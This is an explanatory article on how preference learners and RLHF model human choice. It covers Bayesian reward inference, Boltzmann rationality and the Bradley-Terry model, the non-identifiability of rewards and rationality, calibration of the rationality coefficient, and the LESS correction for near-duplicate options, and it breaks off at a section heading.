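# Models of human rationality and noise in preference learning

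## What does a preference learner have to assume about people?

A preference learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, demonstrations or corrections. Social networks use one to pick a user's next story based on what that user opened before. A robot can use one to learn a chore from a person's demonstration, and chatbot companies use one to turn people's judgments about answers into a training signal.

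Preference learning is appealing because people are bad at writing down what they want in a form a machine can use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The robot's score would have to be computed from its sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write that function. Human behaviour is plentiful, though, and it ought to carry information about what people want.

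People's behaviour reflects more than their values. People misread labels, run out of time, forget things, and eat food they had resolved to avoid. A learner can infer values from behaviour only if it has some model of how values produce behaviour, and its designers have to supply at least part of that model before it observes any choices.

### The vocabulary

Preference learning borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. A reward function assigns a numerical score to outcomes or actions. In preference learning, it represents what a person values, and estimating it from the person's behaviour is called reward inference.

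The task usually takes the form of a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For someone walking to dinner through a grid of streets, the states are the street corners and the actions are steps in each direction. The transition probabilities give the chance that a step ends where the walker meant it to, the rewards are attached to the restaurants, and the discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of turning left at a particular corner.

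The planner is the procedure that turns a person's reward function and beliefs into a policy, which describes how they behave. Two people who like vegetarian food equally can take different routes to a restaurant because one plans ten corners ahead and the other plans two. A person's skill at getting what they want is part of the planner, and so are all their biases.

A learner observes neither the reward function nor the planner. In place of the planner it uses a human model (some papers call it the observation model), which is the assumed probability of each choice given a reward function. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes the same idea in psychology. Its "forward model" predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs, and its "inverse model" infers goals and beliefs from behaviour.

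### Running the model backwards

The standard way to work backwards is Bayes' rule. Write $r$ for a candidate reward function and $c$ for the choice the person made:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Here $P(r)$ is the prior, the probability of the reward function before the choice is observed. $P(c \mid r)$ is the likelihood, which is the human model. $P(r \mid c)$ is the posterior, the probability of the reward function after the choice is observed. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) sets the problem up this way, with an expert's actions as the evidence. It uses a probability distribution because a single best answer would hide how much the evidence leaves undetermined. The paper illustrates this with a four-state toy problem in which three quite different reward functions all explain the same behaviour.

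A smaller example shows how much work the human model does. A person picks an apple over a banana, and beforehand both orderings were equally likely. Suppose people take the fruit they like less 10% of the time. Someone who prefers apples then picks the apple with probability 0.9, and someone who prefers bananas picks it with probability 0.1, so

$$P(\text{prefers apples} \mid \text{picked the apple}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

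If people err 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a posterior of 0.6. If they err 50% of the time, their choice is random and the posterior equals the prior.

More data can correct for random error of this sort. If the person picks the apple three times in a row, the posterior rises to about 0.77 under the 40% error rate, and to more than 0.998 under the 10% rate. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn each other's values, found in simulation that estimates converged on a chooser's true preferences over repeated observations, at a speed that depended on how random the choices were. Because the simulated choosers behaved as the theory requires, this result is more a check of the method than evidence about people.

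If the fruit is in two closed lunch bags with the labels swapped, a person who wants a banana takes the bag marked "banana" and gets an apple. A learner that accounts only for the 10% error rate wrongly assigns a probability of 0.9 to "prefers apples", and more picks of this kind strengthen the wrong conclusion. After ten, the odds in favour of apples are 9 to the tenth power, or roughly 3.5 billion to one.

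A learner whose human model includes the swap would get 0.1 from the same first pick. A learner that gives the swap a 50% chance stays at 0.5 however many picks it sees, because "likes apples, read the label correctly" and "likes bananas, fooled by the label" predict the same picks every day.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour demonstrated in a sequential task, such as driving a route or tidying a room. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal, and even then found that many reward functions fitted it equally well. Ramachandran and Amir allowed the expert to make mistakes, but still assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy throughout, which rules out someone who is experimenting or improving at the task.

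Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgments, usually comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which was better. They fitted neural networks to the answers while training an AI system to maximize the reward the networks predicted.

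RLHF relies on a model of human choice, even though the contractors only click on a clip. Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward (a version of Boltzmann rationality, the field's default), with an additional 10% chance that the contractor answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is obviously better. They set the 10% by hand, and because a random choice between two clips is right half the time, it implies a minimum error rate of 5%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes standard practice as using a single fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback, and proposes letting that number vary with context.

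### Noise and bias

The label swap was contrived, but real people often make errors in a consistent direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Perhaps the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work. The student could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. People find the second explanation implausible because they know that people tend to underestimate how long work will take. A learner that models errors as random has no information about their direction, so it cannot choose between the two explanations.

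Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, phoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages exclude four students who still had not finished when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true gap was, if anything, larger.

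If errors were random and symmetric, about half the students should have met their own forecasts, but only 29.7% did. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, the students forecast an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even that forecast.

Unlike noise, a systematic bias like this has a consistent direction and does not average out. But because it is predictable, a learner can correct for it. The students' forecasts correlated at 0.77 with their actual finishing times, so a learner that accounted for the optimism could shift the dates later and get useful information from them.

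The correction needed varies, though. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues eliminated the optimism by having people connect their past experiences to the prediction. In another, observers predicting someone else's completion time guessed too late. A designer who sets the correction by intuition about other people could easily overcorrect.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a learner that attributes the student's late nights to an excessive taste for short-term rewards. It might infer that the student enjoys writing at 3 a.m. for its own sake, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

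Predicting a person's behavior accurately doesn't guarantee inferring their values correctly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what this person cares about.

### What a human model has to specify

Ho and Griffiths write that engineers regularly ask them for the latest model of human behaviour in a format that can be used directly in a control system, and that no such model exists. This is less surprising given what the model would have to contain.

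A preference learner needs to know which options the person was choosing between, known as the choice set. If a bowl held only apples, picking an apple reveals nothing about which fruit the person prefers. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but usually the learner has to guess them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button and doing nothing. The learner assumes that pressing the button makes the robot stop where it is, and that doing nothing lets it carry on with what it was about to do. Pressing the button is then evidence that the person prefers the robot to stop. This approach gets information out of a very sparse signal, but Jeon and colleagues note that it is risky, because the learner never observes the choice set and may get it wrong. For example, if someone didn't press the button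 because they never noticed the robot, the learner could wrongly take this as evidence that they wanted it to carry on.

The model also has to account for what the person believed. One of the walkers in Evans and colleagues' grid town takes the long way round to a vegetarian cafe. She may have been avoiding the doughnut shop on the short route, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. If she knew it had closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

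A preference learner also has to assume something about how far ahead people plan. Shah and colleagues simulate a short-sighted agent that goes straight to a small reward nearby without considering a bigger one farther away. A learner that assumes full foresight would infer that the agent is indifferent to the bigger reward.

A preference learner also has to assume something about people's attitudes to time and risk. Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, yet some of them would take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, even though the amounts and the extra one-day wait are the same. Someone who turns down a bet may not want the prize or may dislike betting, and the learner can't tell which from a single refusal.

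The model also needs separate assumptions about noise, including how often people make mistakes and whether they make fewer when more is at stake. Finally, it has to include an assumption about whether the person is trying to communicate. People change how they act in response to the machine, and someone who knows a robot is watching may act in a way meant to show it what they want.

These pieces are not independent. When another of Evans and colleagues' walkers sets off towards the cafe and ends up in the doughnut shop, their model allows two explanations. Her choices may be very noisy, or she may have failed to foresee the temptation. They therefore infer preferences, beliefs, attitude to time and noise together. This reflects the ambiguity, but the answer still depends on which possibilities they put into the model.

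### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Without assumptions about people, a preference learner cannot work out both a person's reward function and their planner from behavior, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their setup, the learner knows the environment perfectly and already knows the person's entire policy, so further observation would add nothing. It has to split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)$ is the policy.

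The trouble is that any reward function will do. For whatever $R$ one likes, there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs the observed policy regardless. A more disturbing case is the mirror image. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. It follows at once that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A person who maximises a reward function and a person who minimises its negative act identically in every situation. For example, someone who loves apples and always picks what she likes makes the same choices as someone who hates apples and always picks what she hates.

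Some ambiguity in reward inference is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes nobody's preferences. Other ambiguity goes away if the learner watches an optimal person in enough different environments. But ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational the person is remains however many environments the learner observes. As a result, whatever the learner does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

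The usual fix for problems like this is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that Occam's razor does not help. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, and silly explanations, such as "this person wants nothing and just behaves this way", are among the shortest. They argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must include details like why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That claim is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the whole simplicity argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. The basic impossibility result does not depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

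People work out each other's wants every day and often agree, so they must share some starting assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner cannot get them from observation alone. Even a weak assumption helps. For example, assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the apple-hater. The theorem rules out only a learner with no assumptions and leaves open how good the ordinary assumptions are.

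What a preference learner can find out depends heavily on what it assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning a task. If the preference learner assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can recover the person's favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing about how the other actions rank. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate the entire reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. This is possible because a Boltzmann-rational person makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so the frequency of each mistake reveals how bad the person considers it.

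## Why is Boltzmann rationality the default?

A Boltzmann-rational person makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and one formula fixes how much less often. If the person picks an option $c$ from a choice set $C$, and $r$ gives the reward of each option, then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1.

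With two options $a$ and $b$, only the difference in reward matters:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(a) - r(b))}}$$

For two options, Boltzmann rationality is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. With β = 1, a person takes the better option 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and over 99% when it is higher by 5. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

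In an MDP, the immediate reward of a step says little about where the step leads. The formula therefore uses the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Suppose a walker can turn left to a noodle shop worth 10 or right to a cafe worth 8. At β = 1, she turns left 88% of the time. If both places are so far away that discounting halves their value, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1 and she turns left only 73% of the time, though her tastes are the same.

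### Where the formula comes from

The exponential looks arbitrary, but several quite different starting points lead to it.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks apples three times as often as bananas, that ratio should stay the same when pears are added. It follows that each option $c$ has a positive weight $v(c)$, and that people choose it with probability $v(c) / \sum v(c')$. If the weight depends only on the reward $r$, and adding the same amount to every reward leaves choice probabilities unchanged, then each extra unit of reward must multiply the weight by the same factor. This gives $v = e^{\beta r}$.

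*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a fuller group of axioms that single out the Boltzmann formula in sequential tasks. It contrasts the formula with ε-greedy choice, in which an agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. If 10% of picks are random and there are two options, the agent chooses the better one 95% of the time and the other 5%, which is odds of 19 to 1. Adding a third option that is worse than both raises the odds between the original two to 28 to 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, those odds would not change. Real people, however, break Luce's rule when some of the options are near-duplicates.

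Random utility models tell a more psychological story. Here the person always picks whatever feels best at that moment, but the feeling about each option is its true reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the Boltzmann formula follows exactly. Taking β = 1 and writing $u$ for how good option $i$ feels, the probability that $i$ beats every rival is

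$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u - r_i)} \exp\Big(-e^{-u} \sum_j e^{r_j}\Big)\, du = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

For other values of β, the spread of the errors is proportional to 1/β. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that, for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model follows if the noise in the reward difference has a logistic distribution of unit scale. The difference between two Gumbel errors has that distribution. There is no particular reason why human errors should be Gumbel. Normal errors would be at least as natural, and they give a very similar curve for pairs but no simple formula for longer menus.

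Jeon and colleagues justify the formula through satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a designer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of $\varepsilon$. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The designer picks the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out distribution that the constraint permits, so as not to build in anything else. Maximising $-\sum p \log p$ for a fixed value of $\sum p\,r$ gives

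$$\log p(c) = \beta r(c) + \text{constant}$$

which is the Boltzmann formula again, with β as the multiplier on the constraint. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. If an apple is worth 1 and a banana 0, someone who earns 0.73 on average has a β of 1, and someone who earns 0.88 has a β of 2.

This last argument is about what the designer knows, not how people think. It supports using the Boltzmann formula when the designer knows only the average shortfall, but designers usually know more, for example that students underestimate how long a thesis will take.

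### Paying to think

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a more general formula by penalizing deliberation. In their example, an antelope fleeing a predator would be eaten before it could work out the best of all possible escape routes.

One derivation starts with the cost of narrowing down possibilities. This cost should depend only on the probability of the narrower set, rise as that probability falls, and add up over successive steps. Narrowing eight equally likely routes to one takes three halvings, so it should cost three times as much as a single halving. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, so reaching an event of probability $p$ costs $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$.

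A decision maker begins with habits $p_0$ and shifts to new choice probabilities $p$, trading the expected gain in utility $U$ against the cost of the shift:

$$\max_p \; \sum_{c} p(c) \left[ U(c) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} \right]$$

The solution is $p(c) \propto p_0(c)\, e^{\beta U(c)}$. If the habits $p_0$ are uniform, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. A high $\beta$ means thinking takes little effort, and the decision maker finds the best option. When $\beta$ falls to zero, the decision maker acts on habit, which need not be random.

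Ignoring habits can make a learner infer the wrong preference. Suppose habit alone would lead someone to order tea 90% of the time, but coffee is worth 1 more to them. At β = 1, the formula gives a 23% chance of coffee. A learner that assumes uniform habits would infer from the 77% of orders that are tea that tea is worth 1.2 more than coffee. The standard model in preference learning leaves out the habit term $p_0$.

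### How it spread

Early IRL assumed that demonstrators were optimal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that several groups then arrived at the Boltzmann distribution at about the same time, for different reasons. Ramachandran and Amir used it in 2007 as the likelihood in Bayesian IRL. Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, which uses the same exponential form but estimates the single most likely reward function instead of a full posterior.

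Christiano and colleagues brought the two-option version into deep learning in 2017. They counted a contractor's answer of "equally good" as half a vote for each clip. They compared the learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. On the usual Elo scale, a reward gap of 1 at β = 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

Their allowance for a 10% share of random answers changes the formula to

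$$P(a \text{ over } b) = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} + 0.05$$

At a gap of 10, the plain formula gives a wrong click a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single careless contractor could greatly reduce the fitted gap. With the allowance, the probability is 1 in 20. The change technically violates Luce's rule, but this made no difference here because the contractors saw only two clips at a time.

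### One formula for many kinds of feedback

People also correct robots, stop them and give them orders. In "reward-rational choice", Jeon and colleagues treat each of these as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a different choice set. A reward function scores robot behaviour, so it cannot directly score a push or an order. The learner therefore needs a grounding function, which maps each option the person had to something the robot could do.

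| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Emergency stop | Every moment at which they could have stopped the robot | The path up to that moment |

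The last row follows Ghosal and colleagues, who assume the person can see the robot's planned path and picks where to end it. This extends the simpler choice between pressing the off button and doing nothing.

The choice set determines what the learner can find out. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. Someone compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and picks the path around it. If the person makes no mistakes, this rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but the learner finds out nothing about the destination, because both paths end in the same place. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, this also rules out reward functions that make the destination bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere.

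Language works the same way. A robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still could have said so, and a learner that considers the other available sentences will account for this.

Large choice sets make the Boltzmann formula hard to compute. A demonstration of 25 moves in four directions has about a quadrillion alternatives, and the formula's denominator sums over all of them, so learners have to approximate it. A person also can't choose a whole trajectory in advance if they might slip at random along the way. Ghosal and colleagues therefore model a demonstration as a series of separate choices, one for each action. They use a "soft" Q-value, which takes into account that the person's later choices will also be noisy.

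The learner combines different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each. This treats them as independent, which is reasonable if the robot chooses which kind to ask for. If the person chooses, the choice itself is informative. For example, someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably thought a nudge was not enough.

### Still the standard in 2026

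RLHF still runs on this model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, calls it the dominant model for the safety finetuning of large language models, and suggests that it has done well because it captures one important fact, which is that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe. A network reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number $r$. For each pair with a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, training minimises

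$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(w) - r(l))}}$$

There is no β in this expression, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same assumption. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method rewrites the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The rewritten reward contains a term that is practically impossible to compute because it involves every possible answer to the prompt. This term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards.

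That is a good reason to like the formula, but it has nothing to do with how people choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the popularity of pairwise comparisons to their simplicity and to how naturally they fit models of this kind, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Because a consistent preference for confident answers isn't noise, a learner that uses the Boltzmann formula will assign value to confidence, whatever β it assumes.

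### Why comparisons cannot reveal β

Suppose someone picks apples over bananas in 88% of many thousands of comparisons. Then β times the reward gap is 2. That could mean β is 1 and the gap is 2, or β is 4 and the gap is 0.5. More comparisons would measure the product more precisely, but they could not separate β from the gap. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) states that, in general, multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the probability of every possible dataset unchanged.

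The value of β depends partly on the units of reward. A person whose β is 2 when rewards are in dollars has a β of 0.02 when they are in cents, so β = 1 on its own doesn't tell us how rational someone is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measures utility in multiples of a fixed number of game tokens, so that β means the same thing across different games.

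The ambiguity is usually harmless for a single person, but it matters when a learner pools data from several people. Suppose Ann and Ben both pick the apple 88% of the time. Ann might have only a slight preference and choose carefully, while Ben has a strong preference and clicks carelessly. A learner that sets β to 1 for both will infer that their preferences are equally strong.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* avoids this problem for crowdworkers by assuming that they all share the same rewards, so differences in consistency must come from the workers. The method gives each worker a β between −1 and 1, where 0 means a spammer who answers at random and −1 means an adversary who reverses the answers. It still has to fix the overall scale by convention, and it doesn't help if Ann and Ben have different tastes. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*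 (2025) allows tastes to differ and divides each person's fitted reward by an estimate of their β, so any error in that estimate carries over into the reward.

Outside information can determine the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves the same problem in a model with normally distributed noise by adding data on whether individual answers clear two fixed quality thresholds. The two thresholds set the zero and the unit of the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer.

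The problem gets worse if β can change from one question to the next, for instance because people pay more attention to some questions than to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if people can also lean towards one option by default, any reward function can explain any set of comparison probabilities. Economists call this a failure of identification, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the defining challenge of working with observational data.

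### Calibrating β on known rewards

A learner can separate β from the reward by watching people pursue a reward function it already knows. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their main setting was a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. The reward function assigns a value to each of four colours.

During calibration, the learner gave a simulated person four randomly chosen reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. It then picked the β that made this feedback most probable. Next, the person gave five more pieces of feedback based on a new reward function, unknown to the learner. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with an "oracle" that was given the true value. They measured regret, scaled so that 0 means the inferred reward function leads to behaviour as good as the true one would, and 1 means behaviour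 no better than random.

When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average and did about as well as the oracle. The default did much worse when people were noisier than it assumed, but it did fine when they were less noisy.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. One concerns a mistake that lowers a person's reward by $\Delta$. Under the true reward function, the learner assigns this choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta \Delta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the value of β that the learner assumes. When two options differ in reward by 1, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives the mistake a probability of 27%, and one that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 1%. The second learner will therefore favor some other reward function under which the mistake was a good choice.

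Another proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ rises. When $\hat\beta$ is zero, the learner learns nothing from the person's choice. As $\hat\beta$ goes to infinity, the learner rules out every reward function under which that choice was not optimal, including the true one if the choice was a mistake.

The remaining proposition, which is supposed to show that low values are safe, is that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any $\hat\beta$. This is wrong as stated, because the proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward function. Take a person who always picks the apple, with a true gap of 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 73% under the true reward function and 88% under one with a gap of 2, so the wrong one fits better. But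 the wrong one still ranks the apple higher, so it would lead to the same behaviour. In the simulations, assuming too low a β also made the learner's estimates of the reward values worse but hardly changed its regret.

So the practical advice survives the bad proof. Without a good estimate of β, it is better to guess low.

### Calibration when people are biased

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases, whom no value of β describes correctly. Some were myopic and discounted the future too steeply. Others had an "extremal" bias and cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. A third group was too optimistic or pessimistic about where their moves would take them. With their demonstrations, the fitted β did better than the default for the myopic and extremal groups but made no difference for the third.

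When people had both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for an oracle that knew the exact biases. In effect, calibration made the learner give less weight to these people's behavior. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 closed much of the gap, while raising it to 5 made the results worse.

However, there was often a large gap between the fitted β and the oracle. When the simulated person was extremely optimistic, the Boltzmann model could not closely match their behaviour under any candidate reward function. When the person was extremely myopic, the model fitted well, but about equally well under every reward function, so the learner still could not identify the right one.

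### Which feedback to ask for

A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because it is a choice from a huge set, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this advantage depends on β. Demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even if β was the same for both. A noisy demonstrator may choose any of thousands of options, most of which reveal little, whereas the learner can pick two options for a comparison so that the answer is informative. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

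A learner with the wrong β can therefore choose the wrong questions as well as misinterpret the answers. In one simulation, the learner assumed a β of 1 for every type of feedback, but the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. Using the correct β was particularly important for choosing questions in this case. In another simulation, the learner assumed 10 when the true values were 1 or lower, and using the correct β was more important for interpreting the answers.

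The study with real people had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which they could see on screen. They steered a marker with arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept sliding if they hesitated. For each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on the other four and tested it on that one.

Fitting β improved results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and especially when the learner chose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. These p-values deserve some caution because the 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials from the same person are not independent. The researchers also made the demonstrations difficult on purpose, so it is not surprising that a default of β = 1 did badly on them.

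The bigger obstacle is getting the calibration data. Ghosal and colleagues concede that their method requires people to pursue a reward function the researchers already know. This is easy to arrange when the reward is a list of points per coloured tile, but there is no such list for what a person wants from a chatbot or a career. A β measured while people pursue assigned points also may not apply when they choose for themselves, since they could be more careful or more conflicted when the outcome matters to them.

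## Where does the Boltzmann model misdescribe human choices?

Calibration finds the β that best fits a person's choices, but some patterns in human choice don't fit the Boltzmann formula at any β. Researchers have proposed fixes for several of these mismatches. Some fixes need only a little extra arithmetic, while others need several neural networks or a new way of collecting data.

### Duplicate options

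Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. All three options have the same reward, so the Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of 1/3, and the total share of the bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A commuter who doesn't care about the color of the bus would still drive half the time. Changing β doesn't fix this, because β multiplies differences in reward and the three rewards are equal.

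The mistake comes from Luce's rule that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of car to red bus start at 1 to 1, and the formula keeps them there when the blue bus arrives, although they should rise to 2 to 1. In the random utility interpretation, the mistake comes from giving every option an independent error, even though someone who is in the mood for a bus today is in the mood for both buses.

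People rarely choose between identical buses, but a robot's choice set contains many nearly identical options. For any path across a room, there are countless others that differ from it by a centimetre. Some regions contain many similar paths, while others, such as a narrow gap between two obstacles, contain few.

The Boltzmann model can distort inferred values when some options are nearly identical. Suppose one path goes to the left of an obstacle and three nearly identical paths go to the right. Someone with no preference between the sides goes left half the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 would predict that such a person goes left only a quarter of the time, so it infers that the left path is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than each path on the right. The inferred gap depends on how finely the programmer divided the room into paths, and with 100 paths on the right it grows to 4.6.

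Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, repair this by dividing each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, $R(\xi)$ is its reward (with β folded in), and $s$ is the similarity between two paths. Similarity is highest for paths with identical features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. In the commuter example, suppose the two buses have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the car. The similarities then sum to 1 for the car and 2 for each bus, counting each option's similarity to itself, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and half the trips are still by car.

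Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model and LESS on online participants, who saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could choose between equally short paths on the left and right, and 47.5% went left. Another group had two extra paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicts that the left share falls to 23%, while LESS predicts that it stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one.

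The study was small, however. The 41% comes from 37 people, and both predictions rest on the 47.5%, which comes from 40 others. The significance test treats the 47.5% as exact, and when its uncertainty is included, the evidence against the Boltzmann formula is borderline significant. The result is in the expected direction, but the bus argument is more convincing than the experiment.

In simulations, LESS recovered the reward function better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people followed LESS, and worse when they followed the Boltzmann model. So a designer who doesn't know which model people follow can't assume that LESS will do better.

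Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people physically guide a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep it away from a laptop. The learner approximated the sum over all possible paths with a random sample. The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples and measured how much the answers disagreed. In the laptop task, the answers agreed more under LESS than under the Boltzmann model when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths, and equally under both at 300 and 1,000 paths.

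The result reversed when the demonstrations of all 12 people were pooled, and LESS gave less consistent answers than Boltzmann inference. The paper's explanation is that demonstrations in sparse regions dominate Boltzmann inference. A set of 12 demonstrations is likely to include one in a sparse region, which pulls every answer the same way. The answers are then consistent, but they could all be wrong. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment can't show which method was more accurate.

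LESS needs no extra data from people. With 1,000 sampled paths, it requires about half a million similarity calculations, which is little work for a computer. Choosing the features that define similarity is harder. If people think of paths as "left" and "right" but the robot has no feature for which side a path takes, the correction may miss the duplicates. LESS still beat the Boltzmann formula in a simulation with such hidden features, though Bobu and colleagues warn that the advantage could disappear in a worse case.

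### Decoys and compromises

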